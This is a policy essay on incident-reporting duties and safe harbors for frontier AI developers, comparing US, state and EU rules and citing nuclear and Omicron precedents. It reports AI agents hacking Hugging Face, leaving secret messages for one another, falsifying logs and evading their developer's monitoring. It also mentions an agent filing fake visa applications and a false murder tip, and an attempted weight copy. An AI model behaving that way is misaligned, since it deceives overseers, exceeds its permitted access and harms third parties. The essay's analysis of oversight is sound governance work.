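The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first major test of SB 53. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, Mission Local, 2026), Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a state legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The office later added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

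Snow was plainly right about three of the four categories. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Snow's position is more doubtful for the fourth category, deception. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. They were taking a hacking test, but the law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this one apparently was not. The state could reasonably have argued that 1,200 agents evading their developer's monitoring showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. But Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August.

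His answer also shows how much the law relies on the developer's judgment. OpenAI had to decide whether its agents' behavior had materially increased a catastrophic risk, and outsiders could not check that decision until investigators had seen the logs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any developer was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the breach, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but this doesn't prove that it had to. The code of practice lists cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories report within five days, but the act's own definition requires serious harm, and its duties are hard to apply to a model that a company is still testing. OpenAI may have notified the EU as a precaution, which would make sense for a company facing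 fines based on its turnover. GovAI adds that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation of such incidents or make developers routinely share the lessons with each other.

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20. In the next table, each deadline runs from that day, as if every text had been in force. The last column covers a hypothetical near-miss in which a filter kept the agents inside OpenAI's network.

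| | The actual breach | Report due | The same agents, stopped by a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not reportable, according to officials | – | Not reportable on the same reading |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not reportable | – | Probably not reportable |
| EU AI Act and code | OpenAI notified the authorities | July 25 | No duty |
| FRONTIER Act | Reportable as a loss of control | July 23 | Doubtful, because the bill does not define loss of control |
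| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reportable as unauthorized access | July 27 | Reportable as an attempt, unless the exception for tests applies |

The dates could have been earlier. Mission Local notes that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period would start once the company knew enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and a regulator might have argued that OpenAI reached that point weeks before July 20.

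Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill at the time, and since the attack they have called for strengthening SB 53.

### What is left to reward

Safe harbors in aviation and environmental law mostly encourage people to report things they could lawfully keep to themselves. If the law requires a report, a developer that files one is only obeying the law, and critics can fairly ask why it should receive protection for doing so.

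Part of the answer is that the strength of a reporting duty depends on the penalty for breaking it. In the first section's example, reporting a near-miss costs the developer $6 million, and hiding it carries a 20% chance of losing $20 million. The next table adds the maximum fine for not reporting under three of the texts. It assumes that the event is reportable, that the near-miss is discovered 100 days after the deadline, and that a missing report counts as a continuing violation under the two bills.

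| Fine for silence | Loss if discovered | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $4m |
| California: $1m | $21m | $4.2m |
| FRONTIER Act: $1m a day | $120m | $24m |
| AI Incident Reporting Act: $2m a day | $220m | $44m |

California's fine gives the developer little reason to report, since it would have to exceed $10 million before reporting became the better choice. A state that keeps its fine this low still needs a safe harbor to get reports, even where reporting is mandatory. With daily fines, the duty to report is strong enough without a safe harbor, at least in theory.

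Daily fines create a different problem because they can discourage late reports. Suppose the developer misses the deadline under Moran's bill, and its managers learn of the mistake 30 days later. The bill lets the government use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself, so filing now would expose the developer to a fine of up to $60 million. Staying silent has an expected cost of $44 million in the table. The Commerce Secretary would have to consider good-faith efforts and might impose a much smaller fine, but the developer couldn't count on that. An amnesty for late reports would help, as long as it kept some penalty for the delay so that developers didn't treat the deadline as optional.

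Requiring a developer to report is also easier than controlling what the report contains. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement". Two uninformative sentences could meet that last requirement. Moran's bill would require much more, including any known safeguard failure and the likely cause. A regulator still can't easily tell whether engineers have written down everything they suspect, so protection for candid reports remains useful. Moran's bill sensibly combines the most demanding content requirements with the strongest protection, since detailed reports are the riskiest to file.

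A developer that reports on time avoids the fine for failing to report but can still be penalized for the weak control that caused the event. To encourage developers to do more than the reporting duty requires, a legislature could reduce that penalty for those that, for example, report within a day, share the logs and repair the control.

### Events below the threshold

The law doesn't currently require developers to report most near-misses, so the government learns of them only if the developer volunteers the information or somebody else finds out. This gap also exists outside the United States. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

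One solution is to lower the threshold so that near-misses are reportable, as GovAI recommends. But a duty to report events that outsiders seldom discover is hard to enforce, and a low threshold could give the regulator more reports than it can handle. If a tenth of the tens of thousands of security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly examining showed a model trying to get around a safeguard, Moran's bill could produce thousands of reports, and the Commerce Secretary would have to mention each one to ten members of Congress.

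Voluntary channels can take reports of events that fall below any mandatory threshold. Wei and Heim, who examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, consider such channels alongside mandatory thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a voluntary agreement to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though it is unclear how they use it. The institute describes no government involvement in the exchange, and the agreement cannot waive a penalty.

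The texts protect voluntary reports less than mandatory ones. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes an online portal for reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risk assessments. The portal has no category for near-misses. A developer could report one anyway, but SB 53's exemption from public-records requests covers reports of critical safety incidents, so a near-miss report might not qualify. Moran's bill has the same defect, because it protects information submitted "under this section", and the section covers only mandatory reports. The 2022 cyber reporting act avoids this by giving voluntary reports the same protection as mandatory ones, and a legislator could copy that clause.

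A developer that reports voluntarily also risks misclassifying the event. Suppose a developer in California decides that an event was a near-miss and reports it voluntarily after 40 days. The attorney general concludes from the report that the agent's deception made the event a critical safety incident, which the developer should have reported within 15 days. The voluntary report is now evidence of a missed deadline. A developer that foresees this will either report everything as an incident or volunteer nothing. The "good-faith reporting" clause in Moran's bill only directs the Commerce Secretary to accept reports with incomplete facts, and does not protect a developer that honestly misclassifies an event.

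## Proposed safe harbors for AI developers

No statute specifically addresses developers that voluntarily report a near-miss, so their treatment depends on how officials use their powers. In autumn 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force threatened developers that reported late, but a month later it asked agencies to be more lenient with companies after cyber incidents.

### The Super Intelligence Force changes course

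President Trump set up the task force on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, the task force issued its first instruction to the industry on October 10, just after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false murder tip. It told developers to report runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences, but it named no penalties. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the task force said it would not tolerate late reports or weak repairs and expected developers to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement.

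This probably created no legal duty, although TRT Haber calls it the first binding message to technology companies. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting a week later. International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that the administration had announced no such requirement by mid-November.

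The demand could still change what developers do, because an angry White House can cause a company trouble without a new law. But the threat covered developers that report late as well as those that never report. A developer that finds a two-month-old event in its transcripts can't report it on time, so the threat makes both reporting the event and hiding it riskier.

The task force met on November 12 to discuss cyberattacks involving AI. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official, the task force urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Officials thought the standards agencies use to decide whether to act against a company after a cyber incident might be outdated and might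 discourage companies from sharing information.

Other accounts disagree about who would benefit:

- LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes leniency for AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.
- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes it as relief for companies that suffer attacks because AI overwhelmed their defenses.
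- Reuters, in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, cites an administration statement about encouraging operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The statement treated reporting standards for AI developers as a separate subject.

Geller's version has the best support. He quotes an explanation about organizations that until recently "had reasonable protections in place". That describes a company defending its systems and makes little sense for a company whose agent attacked others. The Reuters account is compatible with this, because banks and energy firms are likely targets. Bloomberg's may be too, since an AI company can also be a victim, as Hugging Face was in July.

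If this reading is right, the relief might have helped Hugging Face but not OpenAI. It would also not help a developer whose filter stopped its own agent, since nobody attacked the developer. The unnamed official's emphasis on AI companies leaves some doubt, but a developer's lawyers would be unwise to rely on the more generous reading.

### What a recommendation can bind

Even on the generous reading, the task force only made a recommendation, and each agency decides whether to follow it. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson belongs to the task force and attended the meeting, according to Shorouk News, so the FTC may be more willing than most agencies. An agency that adopts the relief can also withdraw it. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, so an agency that held off on penalties for 12 months could still seek one afterwards, unless it had promised never to penalize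 events reported during that time.

The safe harbor would bind only federal agencies. California's attorney general could continue with his subpoena, investors and victims could sue, and the European Commission could fine a developer under EU law. Accounts of the safe harbor concern regulatory action, so federal prosecutors could apparently still bring charges. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports Clayton's view that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can address harm from AI. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, which victims enforce through lawsuits, so Clayton seems to expect those lawsuits to continue.

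In the first section's example, reporting a near-miss costs the developer $6 million, including a $3 million penalty, and hiding it costs $4 million on average. If the relief covers near-misses and the developer thinks the agency will keep its promise with probability *w*, reporting costs 6 − 3*w* million dollars on average, which is below $4 million only if *w* is more than two-thirds. If a state imposes half of the penalty, reporting costs $4.5 million even if the federal agency is certain to keep its promise, so the developer stays silent.

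Several things could lower the developer's confidence. The task force's advice could change by mid-February 2027. It adopted its charter on October 15, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, and has 120 days from then to finish its report. Clayton's public remarks also suggest a strict approach. In October, he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which will probably increase pressure for tougher oversight, according to International Business Times UK.

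### Safe harbors, bonds and private exchanges

Researchers and industry bodies have proposed more durable arrangements. GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting. Several of its six other recommendations would affect how well the pilot worked. Developers would have to report near-misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and keep specified data. The most serious cases would be independently investigated. Investigators could then check reports against the logs, so a developer that filed a vague report would risk exposure. More reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer would make unreported near-misses more likely to be discovered, which would give developers a stronger reason to report even without a waiver.

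A pilot makes sense because nobody has measured how many more AI near-misses developers would report with legal protection. A government could offer that protection for a year and compare the number and detail of reports with those of earlier reports. The comparison would be rough because there are only a few frontier developers, and one serious incident could change how all of them behave. Developers would also need a guarantee that their reports would stay protected after the pilot ended.

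A supporter of a federal incident database, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would legally require reports only of events such as deaths and infrastructure failures, and keep near-miss reporting voluntary. This would spare the regulator many minor reports. But developers could then legally stay silent about near-misses, so the safe harbor would have to provide nearly all of the incentive to report them.

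*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from 2024, offers one incentive for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay money in before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. The effect depends on how much money remains at stake. In the running example, hiding becomes the more expensive choice when

20% × ($20 million + remaining bond) > $6 million,

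which requires more than $10 million still in the bond. Suppose the developer pays in $20 million and gets back $4 million a year. After two years the scheme still holds $12 million, and the developer reports. After the third payment it holds $8 million, and hiding is cheaper again. The scheme could avoid this by keeping the whole bond until the developer leaves, or by asking for a new payment whenever it returns an old one.

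A bond is easier to collect than a fine because the scheme already has the money and needn't sue for it. But a developer planning to hide near-misses would not join. Somebody also has to decide what counts as good faith, and a developer that feared losing its money over an honest mistake might stay out too.

The same paper suggests a liability safe harbor where the law creates the reporting system. It would protect companies from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework", a phrase a legislature would need to define more precisely. The narrowest reading would only stop people from suing a developer for filing a report, and the developer's $6 million cost would hardly change. A broader one would bar the report as evidence. The broadest would protect the developer from liability for the event itself, which goes well beyond taking part in a reporting system.

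Developers can also warn each other without going to the government, through a voluntary information-sharing agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. A blocked attempt by an agent to copy its weights could therefore qualify. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* includes autonomous action and loss of control among the risks that call for prompt notice to the right people.

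This channel would get a warning to the companies most likely to have the same weakness, but those companies are also the developer's competitors. A government that relied on the channel would have no independent way to learn how often controls nearly fail.

### Impunity, capture and hiding behind reports

Some critics think developers should face more liability and that any safe harbor would move the law in the wrong direction. Grande (2026), in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The senators argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

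The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related argument about a framework that would require a federal testing center to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The framework would therefore rely on liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbor, to constrain developers.

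Both arguments are persuasive against a safe harbor that covers harm, but much weaker against one limited to near-misses, which by definition have hurt nobody. A legislature could impose heavy liability for incidents and still forgive most of the penalty for near-misses. The two policies support each other, because a developer that faces heavy liability for an incident has more reason to fix the weakness that a near-miss exposed.

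A conflict arises when a reported near-miss leads to actual harm. Suppose a developer reports a near-miss in March but fails to repair the control, and in June an agent uses the same weakness to shut down a hospital's computers. Patients harmed by the shutdown would want to use the March report to prove that the developer knew about the weakness. Forbidding this would protect a developer that reported the problem and then did nothing, but always allowing it would make developers hesitate to report. The best compromise is probably to let victims use the report only if the developer had not made the repair it promised, because the developer controls whether the repair is made.

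Developers could also file many trivial reports and later claim that one of them covered something serious. Limiting relief to the facts stated in a report would prevent this, though the regulator would still have to read the trivial reports.

Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who supervise it, is a harder problem. Clayton is working on common standards with the companies that signed the White House accord, and his deputy Emil Michael is drafting reporting protocols with AI companies, according to Shorouk News. Companies that help define "good faith" or "prompt" also help decide when they will pay a penalty. Officials may need developers' help to write workable rules, because only the developers know what their logs contain. That is a stronger reason to consult them about the content of reports than to let them negotiate the conditions for relief. If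 the regulator published each year how many reports earned relief and how many repairs it checked, outsiders could see whether it was granting relief too easily.

### A model clause

The following clause combines features from aviation, cartel, environmental and evidence law. It assumes a legal duty to report near-misses, as GovAI recommends.

1. **Coverage.** The clause covers near-misses only. If an agent reached anybody else's system, the ordinary rules for incidents apply.
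2. **Recipient and deadline.** Within 72 hours of discovery, the developer sends a short notice to a technical office that has no power to impose penalties. A full account follows within 30 days. Discovery means the moment when any employee has reasonable grounds to suspect a near-miss.
3. **Relief for a prompt notice.** The regulator reduces the penalty for any breach that the developer reports by three-quarters, whoever else knows about the event. It may still recover what the developer gained from the breach.
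4. **Relief for a late notice.** The reduction is one half if the developer had no reason to expect that somebody else would reveal the event. If it did, the regulator treats the event as concealed, but may reduce the penalty by up to one fifth for full cooperation.
5. **Evidence.** The report stays confidential. Nobody may use it, or evidence found through it, against the developer or its employees, except that the regulator may use the report to set the reduced penalty and check the repair. Logs and messages that existed already remain available to anyone who can show an independent reason for seeking them.
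6. **Conditions.** The developer keeps its logs for two years, repairs the control by an agreed date, and lets the office warn other developers without naming it.
7. **Exclusions.** There is no relief for recklessness, a knowing breach of a safety rule, a false report or altered evidence. If the developer misses the repair date and the same weakness later injures someone, that person may use the report in court.
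8. **Honest mistakes.** A developer that reasonably takes an incident for a near-miss does not pay a penalty for missing the incident deadline, provided that it corrects the report within 72 hours of learning of its mistake.

Only a legislature could enact the whole clause, because an agency cannot bar evidence from private lawsuits. In the United States, that legislature would have to be Congress, since the clause must also bind state attorneys general. Foreign regulators could still act on anything they learned.

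### Testing the clause

In one version of the blocked transfer from the first section, an engineer had left the required monitor switched off by mistake, and another engineer notices on June 1. The developer's costs are the same as in the running example: a $3 million penalty, $2 million in lawsuits and $1 million in lost business from bad publicity.

This calculation also assumes, like the earlier one, that the bar on evidence reduces the cost of lawsuits by a fifth and that confidentiality halves the rest, leaving $0.8 million. It further assumes that confidentiality halves the cost of publicity, and that the developer still loses $20 million if it hides the event and somebody reveals it. That loss includes $10 million in penalties, one of them for concealment. Finally, the developer is assumed to break even on the missing monitor, so the regulator has no gain to recover.

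| Report | Penalty relief | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 3 | Three-quarters | $0.75m + $0.8m + $0.5m = $2.05m | $4m |
| July 11, with no sign that anyone else knows | One half | $1.5m + $0.8m + $0.5m = $2.8m | $4m |
| July 11, hours before a newspaper story | At most one fifth | $20m − $2m = $18m | $20m |

The developer is better off reporting in all three cases. Reporting on June 3 costs $750,000 less than reporting on July 11, so a developer that means to report has no reason to delay. The late report still earns relief because the regulator has learned of something it might never have found.

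The newspaper case is the most important for the design. If the clause gave every late report the same 50% reduction, a developer could keep quiet and file only if a journalist called. The story would make confidentiality worthless, so that report would cost $1.5 million in penalties, $1.6 million in lawsuits and $1 million from publicity, or $4.1 million in all. With a 20% chance of a call, waiting would cost $820,000 on average, compared with $2.05 million for reporting promptly, so a sensible developer would not report on June 3. Under the clause as drafted, waiting costs $3.6 million on average (20% × $18 million), so reporting promptly is cheaper.

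A small reduction for the last-minute report is still worthwhile. Without one, the developer would have little reason to explain the event fully before the story appeared, and investigators might have to reconstruct it from the logs.

A different developer might discover its near-miss on July 10 and file the next day, hours before the same newspaper publishes. It gets the full three-quarters reduction because it met the 72-hour deadline. EPA's policy would be stricter if the agency was about to find out anyway, but developers could rely much less on the promised reduction if a leak could void it even when they report promptly. A developer that searches old transcripts, finds a near-miss from eight months ago and files the next day also counts as prompt.

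Disputes would center on whether a developer that reported late had reason to expect exposure. A journalist's email or a formal complaint is easy to date, unlike a rumor that an employee is unhappy. The regulator could require developers to sign a declaration that they know of no pending disclosure, and a developer that signed a false one would lose all relief under the seventh paragraph.

A larger discount would persuade more developers to report near-misses but weaken their incentive to prevent them. With a three-quarters reduction in the penalty, prompt reporting is cheaper than waiting for a call whenever the chance of discovery is above about 11%. With a one-third reduction, that threshold rises to about 18%. The smaller discount would still persuade the developer in the example, which would pay $3.3 million in total. But outsiders rarely learn of a near-miss that stays inside a developer's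 own network, so the larger discount is probably the better one to start with. A pilot could show whether developers become more careless under it.

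## States that reported on themselves

The model clause works only if a legislature can bind everyone who might punish a reporter. No legislature has that power over states, so a state that reports on itself depends on how other states choose to react. Governments that have begun to discuss AI dangers with each other, as the United States and China agreed to do in September 2026, have few precedents to learn from. Three of the best documented concern secret nuclear work, and a fourth concerns a new variant of the coronavirus.

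The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Under a safeguards agreement, a state must declare what nuclear material it has and what it does with that material. Inspectors report breaches to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board finds a state in noncompliance, the agency's statute requires the Board to tell the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

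### South Korea

On August 23, 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that government scientists had enriched uranium in a laboratory without declaring it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes other undeclared work that inspectors then learned of.

| Activity | Quantity | How the IAEA learned of it |
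|---|---|---|
| Enrichment with lasers, 2000 | 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, averaging about 10% uranium-235 and reaching 77% | South Korea's declaration |
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | 0.7 grams of plutonium in the irradiated fuel, of which South Korea thought it had recovered under 40 milligrams in solution | Particles that inspectors found in 1997; South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004 |
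| Production of uranium metal, 1980s | About 154 kilograms, not enriched | Inspectors' visits after the declaration |
| Chemical enrichment, 1979–1981 | A very small amount, barely enriched | A question from the IAEA, based on published information |

According to The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium*, a bomb needs at least 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or about 7 kilograms of plutonium. South Korea had produced about one 75,000th of that weight of uranium, most of it enriched to far below weapons grade, and one 10,000th of that weight of plutonium.

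Only the first of the four disclosures was close to voluntary, and South Korea had resisted making even that one. It refused inspectors' requests to visit its laser center in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it let them visit but not take samples, and still maintained that its laser program used no nuclear material.

By then South Korea had accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and requires fuller declarations. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that the research institute responsible told its own ministry about the enrichment only in late June 2004, and had apparently thought the amount small enough to hide. One person quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2004) thought the South Koreans had probably realized that inspectors would discover it. In terms of the reporting-cost model, the Protocol had raised the chance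 of discovery enough that reporting the enrichment looked better than hiding it.

The government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, however, a diplomatic source in Vienna thought that higher officials had probably known, given the expensive equipment, the 14 scientists involved and the earlier attempts to deceive the agency.

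On November 26, 2004, the Board called South Korea's failure to report "of serious concern". It also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued, and it welcomed the country's cooperation (IAEA, 2004). It did not refer the case to the Security Council.

The Board avoided its duty to refer by never formally finding South Korea in noncompliance. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that this was a mistake, because years of undeclared work with sensitive material plainly amounted to noncompliance. He attributes the Board's restraint partly to South Korea having come forward itself and partly to politics. The Board had not yet made a formal finding against Iran, whose breaches were much worse. The country was also taking part in talks to end North Korea's nuclear program,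 and referring South Korea would have been embarrassing.

Diplomats told The Irish Times that the United States, though South Korea's main ally, wanted the Security Council to take up the case as a precedent for Iran. South Korea lobbied hard against this, and its officials told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that they were satisfied with the result.

In *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council*, Wolfsthal (2004) proposed referring the case for a different reason. He wanted the Council to record the breach, praise South Korea's openness and declare the matter closed, so that North Korea could see what an honest confession would bring. The idea resembles the FAA's waiver for pilots, which leaves a finding of violation on record but removes the penalty. Eight months earlier, the Board had done something similar for Libya.

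### Libya

Libya had hidden a much more serious program. On December 19, 2003, it announced that it would give up its efforts to build nuclear and other banned weapons. The Board later noted that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement for an extended period and had acquired documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon.

The confession followed months of secret talks with the United States and Britain. During those talks, in October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for enrichment equipment to Libya. Libya confessed before anyone had publicly exposed the program, but it knew that the United States and Britain already had good evidence.

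On March 10, 2004, the IAEA's Board found Libya in noncompliance. The resolution, attached to Annan's *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2004), asked the agency's director general to report the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for correcting the noncompliance. The Council dealt with the case on April 22 in a four-minute meeting. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Welcomes Libya’s Decision to Abandon Weapons of Mass Destruction Programmes* (2004), the Council said it hoped Libya's steps would improve other countries' cooperation with Libya and "enhance the security of that country".

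For several years Libya did well out of the decision. Goldschmidt lists the main benefits:

- In April 2004 the United States stopped applying its Iran–Libya sanctions law to Libya.
- In June 2006 it removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.
- In 2007 France agreed to cooperate with Libya on civilian nuclear energy.
- In January 2008 Libya took a seat on the Security Council.

In February 2011 Libyans rose up against their ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and his forces attacked them. On March 17 the Security Council authorized the use of force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces for months, and in October rebels captured and killed him.

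Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry called the country's disarmament a trick to leave it defenseless before an invasion, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment with Iran's refusal to do the same. In 2017 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said that the unfortunate lesson of Libya was never to give up nuclear weapons if you have them.

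The lesson is weaker than these statements suggest. NATO attacked in 2011 because of what Gaddafi was doing to his opponents, and Libya had apparently not enriched any uranium by 2003, so keeping the program might not have given it a bomb in time. The Security Council had not promised to protect his government, either. But a state deciding whether to confess has to consider how long other states' gratitude will last, and in Libya's case it lasted about seven years. Libya also surrendered the program itself, and a confession alone would have left it with more to bargain with.

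### Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran, at Natanz and Arak. Iran first told the IAEA about the Natanz enrichment plants in February 2003, during a visit by the agency's director general.

Building the plants in secret was not clearly a breach. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) explains that, under the arrangement then in force, Iran did not have to provide a plant's design until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Iran did not have to declare the heavy-water plant at Arak at all. It had, however, broken the rules on nuclear material, for example by failing to report about 1,800 kilograms of uranium compounds it imported in 1991.

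Iran made most of its later admissions after inspectors found evidence. When inspectors noticed that 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas were missing, Iran blamed leaking valves. Inspectors then found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) recounts that in October 2003 Iran admitted using the missing gas to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. That month it also admitted separating a small amount of plutonium between 1988 and 1992.

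Even this late and partial confession helped Iran avoid being reported to the Security Council for more than two years. Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept tighter inspections, and in November 2003 the Board did not report it. In August 2005 Iran restarted part of the suspended work, and the next month the Board found it in noncompliance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) records the resolution, which cited a "policy of concealment" up to October 2003. The vote was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions. South Korea, which had escaped such a finding ten months earlier, voted in favor, according to the IAEA's tally (2005).

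The Board still waited before referring the case. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) explains that members twice held back to give Iran another chance to negotiate. China and Russia were also reluctant. Security Council Report (2006) describes a compromise on January 31, 2006, under which the Board would report Iran to the Security Council, but the Council would not act before the IAEA's next report in March. The Board voted 27 to 3 on February 4 to refer the case. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

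Iran argued that the referral had no legal basis, partly because the IAEA's inspectors had never used the word "noncompliance". Goldschmidt rejects this, since the inspectors had not used it about Libya either. But he thinks sparing South Korea made it easier for Iran to claim that the Board applied the rules selectively.

### South Africa and the Omicron variant

In November 2021, South African scientists identified a coronavirus variant with an unusually large number of mutations. The country had broken no rule, and its government reported the variant at once.

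| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 24, 2021 | South Africa reports the variant to the World Health Organization (WHO) |
| November 25 | South African officials announce it publicly; Britain says it will ban flights from six southern African countries from the next day |
| November 26 | WHO names the variant Omicron; EU governments agree to suspend travel from the region; the United States announces a ban on most travelers from eight countries, starting on November 29 |
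| November 30 | Dutch authorities report finding Omicron in samples taken on November 19 and 23 |
| December 15 | Britain lifts its restrictions on the region |
| December 31 | The United States lifts its ban |

The bans arrived just before the main holiday season. South African tourism associations claimed that businesses lost about 1 billion rand, or roughly $60 million, in canceled bookings within days. The figure came from an early survey by an industry that wanted the bans lifted, and it left out the rest of the economy. Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of the sequencing that exposed the variant, warned that laboratories could run out of supplies because so few flights were arriving under the bans. South Africa's foreign ministry said that the country was being punished for its ability to detect new variants quickly.

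Governments had an argument for acting, since nobody yet knew how severe Omicron was or how well vaccines worked against it, and even a short delay would give them time to offer more people booster shots. The choice of countries is harder to defend. The American ban covered several countries that had not reported any cases, but none of the European countries that soon did. The Dutch samples also showed that Omicron had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. In January 2022 WHO's emergency committee advised countries to lift or ease such bans because the bans had failed to stop the variant from spreading.

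### What the health regulations promise

The International Health Regulations, the main treaty on cross-border disease, already tried to make this bargain fair. The 2005 version in force at the time placed duties on both sides:

- **Articles 6 and 7** require a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency, and to share what it knows about unusual events.
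- **Article 43** lets other states go further than WHO recommends. But their measures must rest on scientific evidence, and must not restrict travel more than reasonable alternatives would. A state that significantly interferes with travel must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours.
- **Article 44** asks states to help each other, including with money, "to the extent possible".
- **Article 56** deals with disputes through negotiation, and through arbitration if both sides agree to it.

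The regulations set a specific duty to report, with a deadline, but give the reporting state only vague and slow protection. WHO can ask a state to reconsider a ban but cannot overrule it. South Africa could have asked Britain for consultations under Article 43, but the British restrictions ended after less than three weeks. Even an unusually fast legal process would have ended too late to save the holiday bookings, and the regulations provide no compensation.

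WHO's member states amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for most countries. The United States rejected them. The amendments create a category of "pandemic emergency", give WHO a larger role in helping countries obtain vaccines and other health products, and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries. They do not compensate a state that loses trade or tourism after reporting, and other states may still impose their own travel measures within the limits of Article 43.

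The Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, offers more in return for information. Countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic data. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments, donating at least half of that. The agreement could not open for signature until states had agreed on an annex on how the exchange would work, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

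This exchange responds to an old complaint from poorer countries that they supply samples and then cannot get the vaccines made from them. But it does little for the country that reports first. WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need, so a country that kept quiet until a neighbor reported the outbreak could receive just as much. The agreement also gives WHO's secretariat no power to make countries ban or accept travelers. If another variant appeared under these rules, the reporting country could still lose its holiday-season tourism.

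The funding could help indirectly. If more countries can sequence viruses, a government has less chance of hiding an outbreak, and so less reason to try. Other countries might have detected Omicron within days even without South Africa's report, because travelers had already carried it abroad.

### Who was spared, and why

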